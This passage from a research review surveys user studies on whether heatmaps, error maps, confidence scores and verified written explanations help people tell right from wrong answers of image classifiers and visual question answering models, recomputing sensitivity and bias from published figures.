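*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing all four combinations of answer and heatmap. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. An AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each person saw 20 cases with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The suggestions were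 right 70% of the time.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, from 1 to 7. For heatmaps, this rating mostly reflects placement, because there is little else to judge. The experimenters then split the explanations at the median rating into better and worse ones.

When a wrong suggestion came with a good heatmap or a right suggestion came with a poor one, accuracy fell by 4.9 points (p < 0.05), and people would have done better without an explanation. When the heatmap's quality matched the suggestion's correctness, participants with both kinds of explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than those with none and 4.5 points more accurate than those with a heatmap alone. This implies that heatmaps alone raised accuracy by about 1.8 points in these cases. Over all cases, the differences between the four conditions cancelled out.

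The rule of thumb predicts this pattern. It suggests that people with some medical training notice poor heatmaps and let them influence their judgment, sometimes improving it and sometimes making it worse. But the experimenters varied quality by choosing different cases, not by moving the heatmaps, and an X-ray that produces a poor heatmap may be harder to read for other reasons. Comparing the same X-rays with and without a heatmap would largely solve this problem. However, the cases without explanations had no quality rating, so the experimenters sorted them by the average rating of the other explanations, and the groups of images didn't match exactly.

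Participants took 39.6 seconds per case with a heatmap and 36.0 seconds without an explanation. Whether the explanation was correct did not significantly affect this time. A poor heatmap would probably have slowed people down if it had prompted them to examine the X-ray again. They may instead have used it as a quick reason to reject the suggestion.

Inaccurate explanations had a similar effect in a video task. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that recognises activities in videos and explains its answers to queries. People who saw inaccurate explanations agreed with the system less often and performed worse than people who saw accurate ones, and also performed worse than people who saw none. They probably became suspicious of the system, but since their performance fell too, the suspicion must have made them reject right answers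 or distracted them from the task.

Expertise seems to offer some protection. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified birds with AI help and some explanations were deliberately wrong or didn't fit the picture. These explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In a later experiment on architectural styles, incorrect written explanations also made people worse at the task once they no longer had the AI's help. According to the review, people can use their own intuition to make up for poor explanations in image tasks. If so, the harm could be greater when they can't judge the image themselves.

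### Placebo heatmaps

A placebo heatmap looks like an explanation but is unrelated to the answer beside it, for example because it was taken from another question. If people judged answers as well with placebos as with real heatmaps, any benefit of heatmaps would have to come from something other than what they show about the answer, such as people spending longer on the picture.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a test of this kind outside VQA, comparing real explanations, random explanations and no explanations for three classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. With the 97% classifier, both kinds of explanation lowered trust. With the 76% classifier, people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were real and the most mistrust when they were random, so people could tell the two apart in at least this condition. With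 the 3% classifier, explanations made no difference because people didn't trust it anyway. These results concern trust in a whole classifier and don't show whether people recognised which of its answers were wrong.

The sharp-image heatmaps in the study by Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim are also a mild kind of substitute. When one appeared beside a blurred photograph, it showed what the network had used in the sharp version. Participants rated it as more truthful than the map made from the blurred photograph, although the latter was the faithful one for that image.

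Ray and colleagues tried an even simpler placebo on their automated measure of helpfulness, which tests whether heatmaps are more relevant for right answers than for wrong ones. They put the same soft-edged spot in the centre of every image, and it scored 2.35, compared with 0.4 for the model's real attention maps. The spot contains no information about the model, but this model tended to be right when the relevant objects were in the centre, so the spot covered them more often for right answers. A person who followed the rule of thumb might therefore do slightly better with the fake heatmap than with the real one, although they didn't test this on people.

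A direct test for VQA could take a set of right and wrong answers and randomly show each with the model's own heatmap, with a heatmap moved away from the relevant region, or with none. If people flag more answers as wrong when the heatmap has been moved, they have noticed that it is misplaced and become suspicious. But this alone wouldn't show that heatmaps help people find errors, because the position of a randomly moved heatmap is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The experiment also needs the model's original heatmaps to test whether their placement helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

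### Not noticing, excusing, or not knowing

Experiments give clearer evidence on whether people notice heatmaps that highlight the wrong region than on whether they notice the other two failures. In both Debiased-CAM experiments, participants rated displaced heatmaps lower, even when they saw only one at a time. People may miss smaller displacements, though. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found signs that people tolerate imperfect alignment as long as the heatmap covers the object. They might therefore accept a heatmap that covers the truck and half the street, even if its brightest point is on the street.

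The second Debiased-CAM experiment also provides some evidence about missing knowledge, because participants rated each heatmap before and after they saw the sharp photograph. Only their knowledge of the picture changed between the two ratings. The gap between ratings of displaced and corrected maps widened slightly after they saw the photograph, so a lack of knowledge had hidden some of the misplacement, but on average most of it was visible before. Under weak blur, however, most participants could already recognise the object, so they had little left to learn. The comments about the garbage truck and the dog show how much it can matter when someone can't recognise the object.

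Jabbour's clinicians presumably knew that pneumonia is in the lungs, so ignorance of anatomy is unlikely to explain their errors. They may not have noticed that the heatmap highlighted bone, or they may have noticed and excused it. They may also not have known that highlighted bone could mean the model was responding to the patient's age. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Neither her accuracy figures nor those of Kayser and colleagues can distinguish between these possibilities.

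Three extra questions per case could show whether viewers fail to notice that a heatmap is misplaced or notice but excuse it. Before the heatmap appears, the viewer marks where the model should look. After it appears, she says whether it covers that place, then judges the answer and gives her reason. A clinician who marks the lungs, reports that the heatmap misses them, and still accepts "pneumonia" has excused the misplacement. The first Debiased-CAM experiment used the marking task and a rating of the heatmap, but did not ask people to judge the answer.

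However, viewers are sometimes right to excuse an off-focus heatmap. A viewer who has learned from experience that a model's heatmaps are off-focus almost as often when its answers are right as when they are wrong has good reason to ignore their position. Excusing the heatmaps was a mistake with Jabbour's biased models, because the highlighted bones revealed a real fault.

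## Experiments on other tasks: image classification, medicine and text

Nobody seems to have run a large VQA experiment in which people see the picture and the model's answer, and only some of them also see a heatmap. Experimenters have done this for image classification, where a model picks one label for a whole picture, such as "lorikeet", from a fixed list. Classification involves no question about the picture, so the relevant region is usually the main object. Otherwise the viewer's job is close to checking answers in VQA.

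### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 crowdworkers. Half judged labels for photographs from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 everyday categories, and half judged labels for pictures of 120 dog breeds. The labels came from ResNet-34, a convolutional network that correctly labels about 73% of ImageNet pictures. Before each trial, participants read a definition of the label and saw three sample pictures of it. They then saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence score, and answered yes or no to whether the label was correct.

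One group saw nothing else. Another saw the three training pictures of the predicted category that most resembled the picture (nearest examples). Three groups saw a heatmap:

- Grad-CAM.
- Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the label's score.
- Salient-object detection, in which a separate network marks whatever stands out in the picture. It takes no account of the classifier, so it works as a placebo.

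The table covers ordinary photographs, for which the classifier was right exactly half the time. The shares come from the study's appendix, and the d′ values are this report's own calculations.

| | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | d′ | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 1.34 | 75.1% | 41.7% | 0.47 |
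| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 1.47 | 77.9% | 39.5% | 0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 1.37 | 79.0% | 32.5% | 0.35 |
| Salient object (placebo) | 83.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 | 71.2% | 46.2% | 0.46 |
| Nearest examples | 89.3% | 63.3% | 1.58 | 79.6% | 33.0% | 0.39 |

None of the heatmaps helped people reject more wrong labels on ImageNet. Grad-CAM raised d′ by 0.13, but each group judged only about 300 right and 300 wrong labels, so the margin of error on that difference was roughly 0.33. Results for the three heatmaps also didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that it mattered whether a map was related to the classifier.

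Nearest examples did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the placebo on ImageNet as a whole. In one trial the classifier had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, which is the right place to look for either label. The example pictures showed that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that this bird lacked.

Dog breeds were much harder, and every group rejected fewer than half of the wrong labels. People who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps accepted more labels, both correct and wrong. Across all dog pictures, including some altered to fool the classifier, they were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the confidence score (56.7% against 61.7%). Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen observe that the heatmaps often highlight a broad region of the dog's body without picking out the feature that distinguishes the breed. Such a heatmap may reassure someone who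 doesn't know the breeds, but it doesn't help them much in judging the label.

Heatmaps looked much better when Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen reweighted the study's ImageNet results to match how often easy and hard pictures really occur, but the gain came largely from people agreeing with right labels. The best heatmap group reached 88.8% accuracy, against 84.8% for the group with confidence scores alone and 80.8% for a program that accepted every label above a confidence threshold. Most real cases are labels that the classifier gets right with high confidence. The heatmap groups accepted 96% to 98% of these, and the confidence-only group accepted 92%.

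The dog results show that overall accuracy can be misleading. After the same reweighting, nearest examples gave the highest accuracy of any method, 82.9%, but people who saw them rejected fewer wrong labels than the confidence-only group at every level of difficulty. They scored well because they agreed more often with a classifier that is usually right.

A small follow-up tested 11 machine learning researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.7%. The groups were far too small for a firm comparison, but Grad-CAM evidently wasn't a strong aid even for people who knew how it works.

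*HIVE* (2021) reached a similar conclusion with nearly 1,000 participants. It compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. Explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks for overly fine ratings of vague concepts and hides information that some of these classifiers use. The objection comes from researchers with a rival evaluation method. It mainly concerns ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so it gives little reason to doubt the result for Grad-CAM.

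### Placement scores and people's decisions

Developers usually evaluate heatmaps by whether they cover the right object, which is quick because it needs no participants. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested whether such scores predict how accurately people decide. For 150 correctly labelled pictures from each collection, they scored each heatmap on whether its brightest point fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object, how much the highlighted area overlapped with the box, and whether the overlap was large enough to count as finding the object. They then correlated these scores with the accuracy of the people who saw each heatmap.

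The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections. People often decided correctly even when the heatmap missed the object almost completely.

These correlations probably understate the real relationship. Only about two people judged each picture with each heatmap, so accuracy per picture is very noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Also, all the labels were right, so the test measured whether a well-placed heatmap helps people accept a right label, but not whether a badly placed one helps them reject a wrong label, which is harder and matters more for error detection.

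### Predicting what a classifier will say

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, report that heatmaps improve error detection. Their 631 participants each saw 150 pictures with two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. The classifier had mislabelled 100 of them. Participants knew that it sometimes made mistakes but got no feedback.

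Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would choose the same answer they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. A person who sees a barn expects the answer "barn", and so predicts the classifier's answer well when it is right and badly when it is wrong. One group saw a full explanation, made up of heatmaps and example pictures chosen to be helpful.

| | No explanation | Heatmaps and helpful examples |
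|---|---|---|
| Right labels predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Wrong labels predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All labels predicted | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| d′ (own arithmetic) | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| $c$ (own arithmetic) | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Explanations hardly changed sensitivity but changed response bias a lot. People who saw them expected errors more often, whether or not the classifier had made one. This raised their overall accuracy because two thirds of the classifier's labels were wrong. If the classifier had been right 80% of the time, and people had judged the same shares of right and wrong labels correctly, their accuracy would have been 75% without explanations and 72% with them.

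That comparison mixes heatmaps with examples. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of heatmaps alone with a logistic regression, which measures changes in the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct prediction. Heatmaps raised the log odds by 0.43 when the classifier was wrong and lowered them by 0.56 when it was right.

Both numbers mean that heatmaps made people more likely to predict an error, whether or not there was one. There were only two labels, so anyone who failed to predict a correct label predicted an error. Heatmaps therefore multiplied the odds of predicting an error by about 1.5 when there was one ($e^{0.43}$) and by about 1.8 when there wasn't ($e^{0.56}$). If heatmaps had helped people tell the two cases apart, the first factor would have been clearly larger than the second.

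Yang and colleagues say that heatmaps encourage people to consider that the classifier might be mistaken, which fits a change in bias. Confusion could also contribute, because people who guess more often when a heatmap puzzles them will move towards 50% accuracy, doing worse on right labels and better on wrong ones. The same doubts apply to Alipour's first VQA study, where the gain also appeared mainly on wrong answers.

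In a small experiment, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found what looks more like better discrimination. Their paper, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes how 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. Each picture came with 12 similar training pictures and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps on those 12, but nobody saw one on the picture they were making a prediction about.

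Heatmaps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7% (p = 0.045). That is still low, because the network was wrong on eight of the 14 pictures, so someone who always predicted an error would have scored 57%. The published percentages make it possible to work back to a split by outcome, assuming that the error figures in the paper's conclusion refer to people who saw heatmaps, as the context implies:

| (own arithmetic) | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
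|---|---|---|
| Right results predicted | 152 of 192 (79%) | 153 of 192 (80%) |
| Errors predicted | 95 of 256 (37%) | 119 of 256 (46%) |
| d′ | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Here people predicted more errors without becoming more suspicious of correct results. However, the difference in d′ is within the margin of error, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate outcomes. For example, it included no pictures in which the network correctly detected nothing.

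If the gain is real, people must have learned something general about the network, because they had no heatmap for the picture in question and so couldn't have noticed that it was off-focus. Participants in Alipour's experiment may similarly have learned which kinds of question a VQA model handles badly. People also learned about some features more than others. When asked what the network responds to, those with heatmaps named things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, in 84% of their answers, against 55% for those without. They mentioned background and colour less. If poor lighting had caused an error, the heatmaps might have made people less likely to identify the cause.

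Heatmaps can also distract people from a better clue. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), Shen and Huang showed crowdworkers a picture with its correct label, told them that an algorithm had mislabelled it, and asked them to guess which of five labels it had given. Some workers also saw five heatmaps from three methods. In an experiment with 200 pictures and separate groups of workers, 73% of guesses were correct without heatmaps and 63% with them. In an earlier experiment with less control over who took part, 81% were correct without heatmaps and 73% with them.

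Workers' accuracy fell most where the classifier had confused two things that look alike, from 84% without heatmaps to 66% with them. The other four options were drawn at random from 1,000 categories, so workers could do well on these pictures by choosing whatever most resembled the object. Heatmaps probably made some of them look for a subtler reason. Accuracy also fell, from 59% to 41%, where the classifier had relied on the surroundings, for instance by answering "shower curtain" for a picture of a bathroom with no curtain. One might have expected heatmaps to help most with such errors.

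Everyone in this experiment knew that the label was wrong, so it did not directly test whether heatmaps help people detect errors. Its results are evidence against the idea that people can readily work out from a heatmap why a model went wrong.

### Highlighted words

In text, the equivalent of a heatmap is highlighting on the important words. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested such highlights in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, using questions about short texts. Each of 136 participants judged eight answers, four of them wrong, with the source text in view. Some saw highlights computed from a language model by one of two methods, conservative LRP or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights made by people who had answered the same questions earlier. If one of those people had answered wrongly, their highlights supported the wrong answer. Participants believed that everything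 came from an AI.

| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Only the answer itself | 71.7% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |

With 15 or 16 people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Participants rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of computed highlight, but didn't judge answers better with them. The integrated gradients highlights got the lowest helpfulness ratings, yet participants who saw them judged answers most accurately. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people found these highlights unconvincing and therefore read the text more carefully. Participants did take longer with them than with the human highlights.

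Across all groups, including four that tested written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and rejected 52% of the wrong ones. Nine out of ten mistakes came from accepting a wrong answer. Participants who trusted the AI more scored lower (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues take this as a sign that a helpful explanation can do harm when it supports a wrong answer. But half the answers were wrong and nearly everyone was too accepting, so being more suspicious of every answer would have raised a person's score. The correlations therefore don't show that less trusting participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

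Written reasoning seems riskier than highlighting. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring, adding the AI's written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting had no notable effect. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that when a model's explanation was wrong, people who used it to check factual claims did significantly worse than people with no help.

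Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the mistake itself visible. In an exploratory experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI's route through a maze sometimes crossed a wall, and one version of the explanation marked the crossing in blue. People accepted the wrong answer less often when the explanation made the mistake stand out more. This kind of mistake is easy to recognise because everyone knows a route can't cross a wall, whereas a heatmap on a dump truck doesn't break any such obvious rule.

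### What carries over to VQA

The findings about people are the most likely to hold for VQA. With both classifiers and text, participants too readily expected the model to be right or accepted its answers, as did untrained people predicting a VQA model's success. In the text experiments, as in Alipour's study, participants' ratings of an explanation were also a poor guide to whether it improved their judgment.

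Heatmaps shifted people's bias in opposite directions in two experiments. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where people had to guess the label, heatmaps made them expect more errors. In the experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, where people saw the label, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation made them accept slightly more labels on ImageNet and clearly more on dogs. One plausible reason is that people take a heatmap as confirmation of a visible label, for example when the label names a dog and the heatmap highlights the dog. Without a label, a strange highlight mainly makes them wonder what the classifier is doing. If this is right, a heatmap that makes people warier when they predict whether a VQA model will succeed could make them more trusting once they see its answer.

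Heatmaps have more potential to help with open questions than with fixed labels. In a typical ImageNet photograph, a heatmap on the main object is consistent with nearly any label, so the viewer learns little from its position. In VQA, the relevant region depends on the question. If someone asks about the number on a bus and the heatmap covers the driver, the viewer can notice the mismatch without knowing the answer. However, measurements on VQA models give little reason to expect that such mismatches indicate wrong answers. A heatmap can also show the viewer where to look, which is rarely necessary when the object fills the frame. The poor results on classification therefore don't rule out a benefit for questions about fine detail.

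Nearest examples, the best aid on ImageNet, are harder to use in visual question answering. An answer such as "10,646", read from a table of expenses, doesn't come with a set of training pictures to compare, as a classifier's label does.

The viewer's knowledge matters in every task. The dog experiment resembles VQA on unfamiliar subjects, such as the species of a bird, and suggests that heatmaps may increase agreement on such questions without improving judgment. The experiments by Jabbour and Kayser showed that medical training doesn't remove this problem. People often don't need a heatmap for everyday pictures, as with the sharp photographs in the Debiased-CAM experiment.

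The numbers shouldn't be applied to current VLMs, because ResNet-34 mostly confuses categories that look alike, while a VLM may misread small print or guess from common sense. A VLM can also generate fluent sentences supporting its answer, and given the results on written reasoning, these might influence a viewer more than any heatmap beside them. On the other hand, everyone in the experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen saw a confidence score, which already marked many labels as doubtful. VLM users often see no such score, so they could learn something new from a heatmap that became visibly diffuse when the model's confidence was low. Attention maps don't seem to do this, but other kinds of heatmap might.

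## Explanation designs meant to expose errors

Ordinary heatmaps are not designed to look different when the answer is wrong, so several teams have built explanations that should. Some use a second model to judge how far to trust the first. Others let people change the picture, or the part of it that the model uses, and see whether the answer stays the same. The comparisons below use sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, separately from any general tendency to doubt the model.

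### Error maps

For cases like the dump truck, Ray and colleagues designed error maps, which come from a second network that predicts the VQA model's failures. This failure predictor has four inputs:

- the VQA model's grid of image features
- the question, as an average of number lists for its words
- the VQA model's attention weights
- the scores the VQA model gave to its possible answers

The predictor compresses each of its four inputs to 96 numbers, joins the results, and computes a probability of failure. Training it requires no extra labels, because comparing the model's answers with the correct ones in the VQA dataset shows where the model failed.

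The error map is a Grad-CAM heatmap of the failure predictor. It highlights the image features that raise the score for "the VQA model will fail" rather than the score for an answer. In the truck example, the attention map and the error map both cover the truck, so a viewer who sees both should suspect that the model used the right region but misread it.

An error map therefore explains the failure predictor's output, and only the part that depends on the image. Suppose the predictor predicts a failure because the question begins with "How many", or because the VQA model's top two answers had nearly equal scores. Grad-CAM can't show either reason on the image, so it highlights whatever image features also contributed, even if they mattered little.

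Two groups of crowdworkers saw error maps alongside attention maps, but the type of attention map differed between the groups. One group saw maps from the single layer and head whose maps best separated right from wrong answers on a held-out set of questions (the "selected" map below). The other group saw maps from the failure predictor, which had also learned to match records of where people look (the "human-like" map).

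| | No maps | Error map and selected attention map | Error map and human-like attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 3,300 | 2,250 | 3,960 |
| Accuracy, all cases | 57.18% | 60.00% | 60.13% |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 64.02% | 59.53% | 65.21% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 49.31% | 60.42% | 55.06% |
| d′ (own arithmetic) | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| $c$ (own arithmetic) | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

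Ray and colleagues emphasise the 11-point gain on wrong answers, shown in the middle column. Part of that gain came from workers being more inclined to doubt any answer, since they also did 4.5 points worse on right answers. Workers shown the human-like map caught fewer errors but doubted fewer right answers, and their sensitivity was the same.

Both groups were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than workers who saw no maps or only a plain attention map, but the improvement is modest. Someone who wrongly flags 36% of right answers would catch about 56% of errors at a d′ of 0.52, compared with 49% at 0.34.

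Even if all predictions were independent, the margin of error on the improvement would be about 0.14 for the first combination and 0.12 for the second. The groups also saw different numbers of image-question pairs (660, 450 and 792), and judging from the accuracies, the model was right on about 54%, 47% and 50% of them. Some of the difference between groups could therefore come from how hard the questions were. No group saw an error map alone, or either of the new attention maps alone, so it isn't certain that the error maps caused the improvement.

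The paper's summary gives an improvement of "an expected 30%", which is larger than the measured gains in either percentage points or relative terms. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, a relative increase of 5% to 6%, and accuracy on wrong answers rose by 11 points, a relative increase of 23%. The 30% may be an estimate for cases where both maps score well on the team's measure of helpfulness, because the paper elsewhere ties the figure to "helpful attention and error maps".

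### What the helpfulness measure rewards

Testing every new heatmap on people is expensive, so Ray and colleagues built an automatic substitute. It assumes that viewers follow the rule of thumb, so a heatmap method scores well if its maps are more relevant for right answers than for wrong ones. With $\bar r$ as the average relevance (the rank correlation with human attention) and SE as the standard error of the difference, the score is

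$$\text{HELP} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{SE}}$$

The sign is reversed for error maps, because an error map should cover the relevant region when the answer is wrong. A variant for pairs of maps compares the error map with the attention map and needs no human records.

| | Relevance, right answers | Relevance, wrong answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention map | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
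| Human-like attention map | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.56 |
| Selected attention map | 0.35 | 0.31 | 3.87 |
| Error map | 0.209 | 0.28 | 4.93 |

(Another table in the paper swaps the scores of the human-like and selected maps, but the relevance figures and the text fit the version above.)

The human-like map has by far the highest relevance but only a small gap between right and wrong answers, because it was trained to imitate human attention. Where a person looks depends on the picture and the question, not on whether the model answers correctly, so the heatmap will highlight the truck whether the model answers "dump" or "pickup". A designer who judged maps by how sensible they look would choose this map.

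The helpfulness scores exaggerate the size of the effect because the standard error shrinks as the number of test cases grows, and the test set had 3,120 cases. If half the answers were right, a score of 4.93 corresponds to a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations. A viewer who measured an error map's relevance exactly and used nothing else would have a d′ of about 0.18.

Ray and colleagues report a correlation above 0.97 between helpfulness and people's accuracy. But they calculated it from averages over groups of cases, which hides most of the variation between individual judgments. In the two groups with error maps, helpfulness on the questions that people judged was 4.37 for the combination with the human-like map and 2.54 for the other, yet accuracy differed by only 0.13 points.

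The measure is also easy to game. The fake maps described earlier, which only encode the failure predictor's output as a central blob or random noise, scored 14.51, about three times the real error map's score.

### A plain confidence score as a rival

If a fake heatmap can convey the failure predictor's verdict, designers could show the verdict instead. The predictor was right about 70% of the time, while workers who saw its error maps were right 60% of the time, so they might have done better if they had seen its verdict and always followed it. If right and wrong answers were about equally common when the team measured that 70%, the predictor's d′ was at least 1.05, twice that of the workers. None of the four groups saw the verdict itself, so the study didn't test this. An error map might still help someone work out why the model failed, which a single number can't do.

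For current VLMs, the easiest confidence score to obtain is the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this score on two small open models, using photographs degraded by problems such as compression, camera shake and poor lighting. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the average token probability had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. When the model had to state its confidence in words, it gave nearly the same figure every time (87% to 90% on average), and the AUROC was usually about 0.50.

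That is a large difference between two numbers from the same model, and displaying the stated one would give users no useful information. Token probability was less consistent on the second model, SmolVLM, where its result ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. The results also come from a single researcher working with small models, and in Genpei Zhang's tests the model's own probability was often not the best warning sign.

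Token probabilities can greatly overstate accuracy on other tasks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and a VLM picks it out of 24 similar ones. The probabilities of the model's actions averaged 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. Asking the model separately for its beliefs about which piece the person meant gave a better but still weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.65.

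The same study tested how people respond to a warning. It had 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the puzzle and judge whether the model had picked the intended piece. One group saw only the model's original message, without the board. They accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Another group saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus an expression of uncertainty on some wrong placements. They accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones, a d′ of about 1.0.

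However, the experimenters placed these warnings by checking which placements were wrong, which no real system could do. When they based the warnings on the model's own uncertainty instead, the warnings flagged errors only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55). People deferred to these warnings without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such warnings can do more harm than good. So people can use reliable warnings, but producing them is difficult. The precise descriptions also helped, presumably because participants could compare them with the piece they had in mind.

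A confidence score also has to be informative when the person and the AI disagree, because the person then has to decide which to believe. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and Hou, 2026) studied a question-answering game in which people worked with AI agents and decided when to use their suggestions. The models' reported confidence was close to chance when the human and the AI disagreed. A score can still look good on average because it is high for easy questions that the person would have got right anyway.

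### Quality scores for written explanations

VLMs can also justify their answers in words, and He and colleagues tried to measure whether a particular justification should be believed by people who can't see the image, such as blind users. In their example, a model is asked whether a photograph shows morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. The correct answer is afternoon, but the model answers "noon" and mentions a clock on a building and shadows from a sun at its highest point.

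Their first score, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model confirms. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, and a verifier, by default also GPT-4o, answers them while looking at it. With $K$ questions,

$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{K}$$

The noon explanation scores 0.50, since the shadows don't show what it claims.

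The second score, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. The method hides every mention of a possible answer in the explanation, rewrites each possible answer as a statement, and uses another model to estimate how strongly the explanation implies each statement. If $P_j$ is that estimate for answer $j$ and answer 0 is the one the model gave, then

$$S_{\text{C}} = \frac{P_0}{\sum_j P_j}$$

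The explanation implies "noon" with 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72, because it omits the time shown on the clock. The score is therefore only about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a fairly clear warning.

In the main user study, participants saw a question and LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer and explanation, but never the image. They judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure. Each condition had 30 people, who made 300 judgments in total, half of them on wrong answers. The table gives results on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require some background knowledge.

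| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 0.58 |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 0.56 |
| Product of the two scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 1.31 |
| Confirmed and unconfirmed details, in words | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% | 1.14 |

Accuracy and d′ exclude "unsure" responses. The headline 11.1% gain in accuracy (from 59.1% to 70.2%) and 15.4% reduction in falsely believed answers (from 60.7% to 45.3%) are differences in percentage points.

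Overreliance alone is a poor measure. The random numbers cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, about two thirds as much as the real score did, without improving discrimination. People became warier or said they were unsure more often. The real score more than doubled d′, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with this small sample.

A follow-up study, in which the same people judged each answer before and after seeing a score, was less favourable. Accuracy barely changed when people saw visual fidelity as a number (63.4% before, 63.5% after) or the average of the two scores (63.9% before, 63.5% after). People did become less unsure, so they gave more judgments at about the same accuracy. Showing both scores side by side raised accuracy from 54.8% to 64.2%. The follow-up did not include the product of the two scores, which was the best score in the main study.

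The benefit may also depend on the verifier being better than the model it checks. GPT-4o was right on 91% of the A-OKVQA questions and LLaVA on 70%, so the score partly reflects a stronger model's judgment. If a stronger model is available, a designer could just use its answer. On average, visual fidelity was 0.18 higher for right answers than for wrong ones when GPT-4o checked LLaVA's explanations, but only 0.085 higher when it checked its own. The average gaps were still positive with two smaller verifiers, though they were smaller with one of them.

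Here too, a plain confidence score might have done as well. For LLaVA on A-OKVQA, the probability of the answer's first token was 0.25 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.32 for the product. Token probability also matched the actual share of right answers much more closely, with an average error of 0.046 against 0.164. He and colleagues found that users made better decisions when this match was closer, but they didn't test token probability on people. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of university-level questions, token probability no longer differed significantly between right and wrong answers, while the product still did.

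These results don't transfer directly to people who can see the image, since they could often just look at the clock.

### Disagreement and cropped evidence

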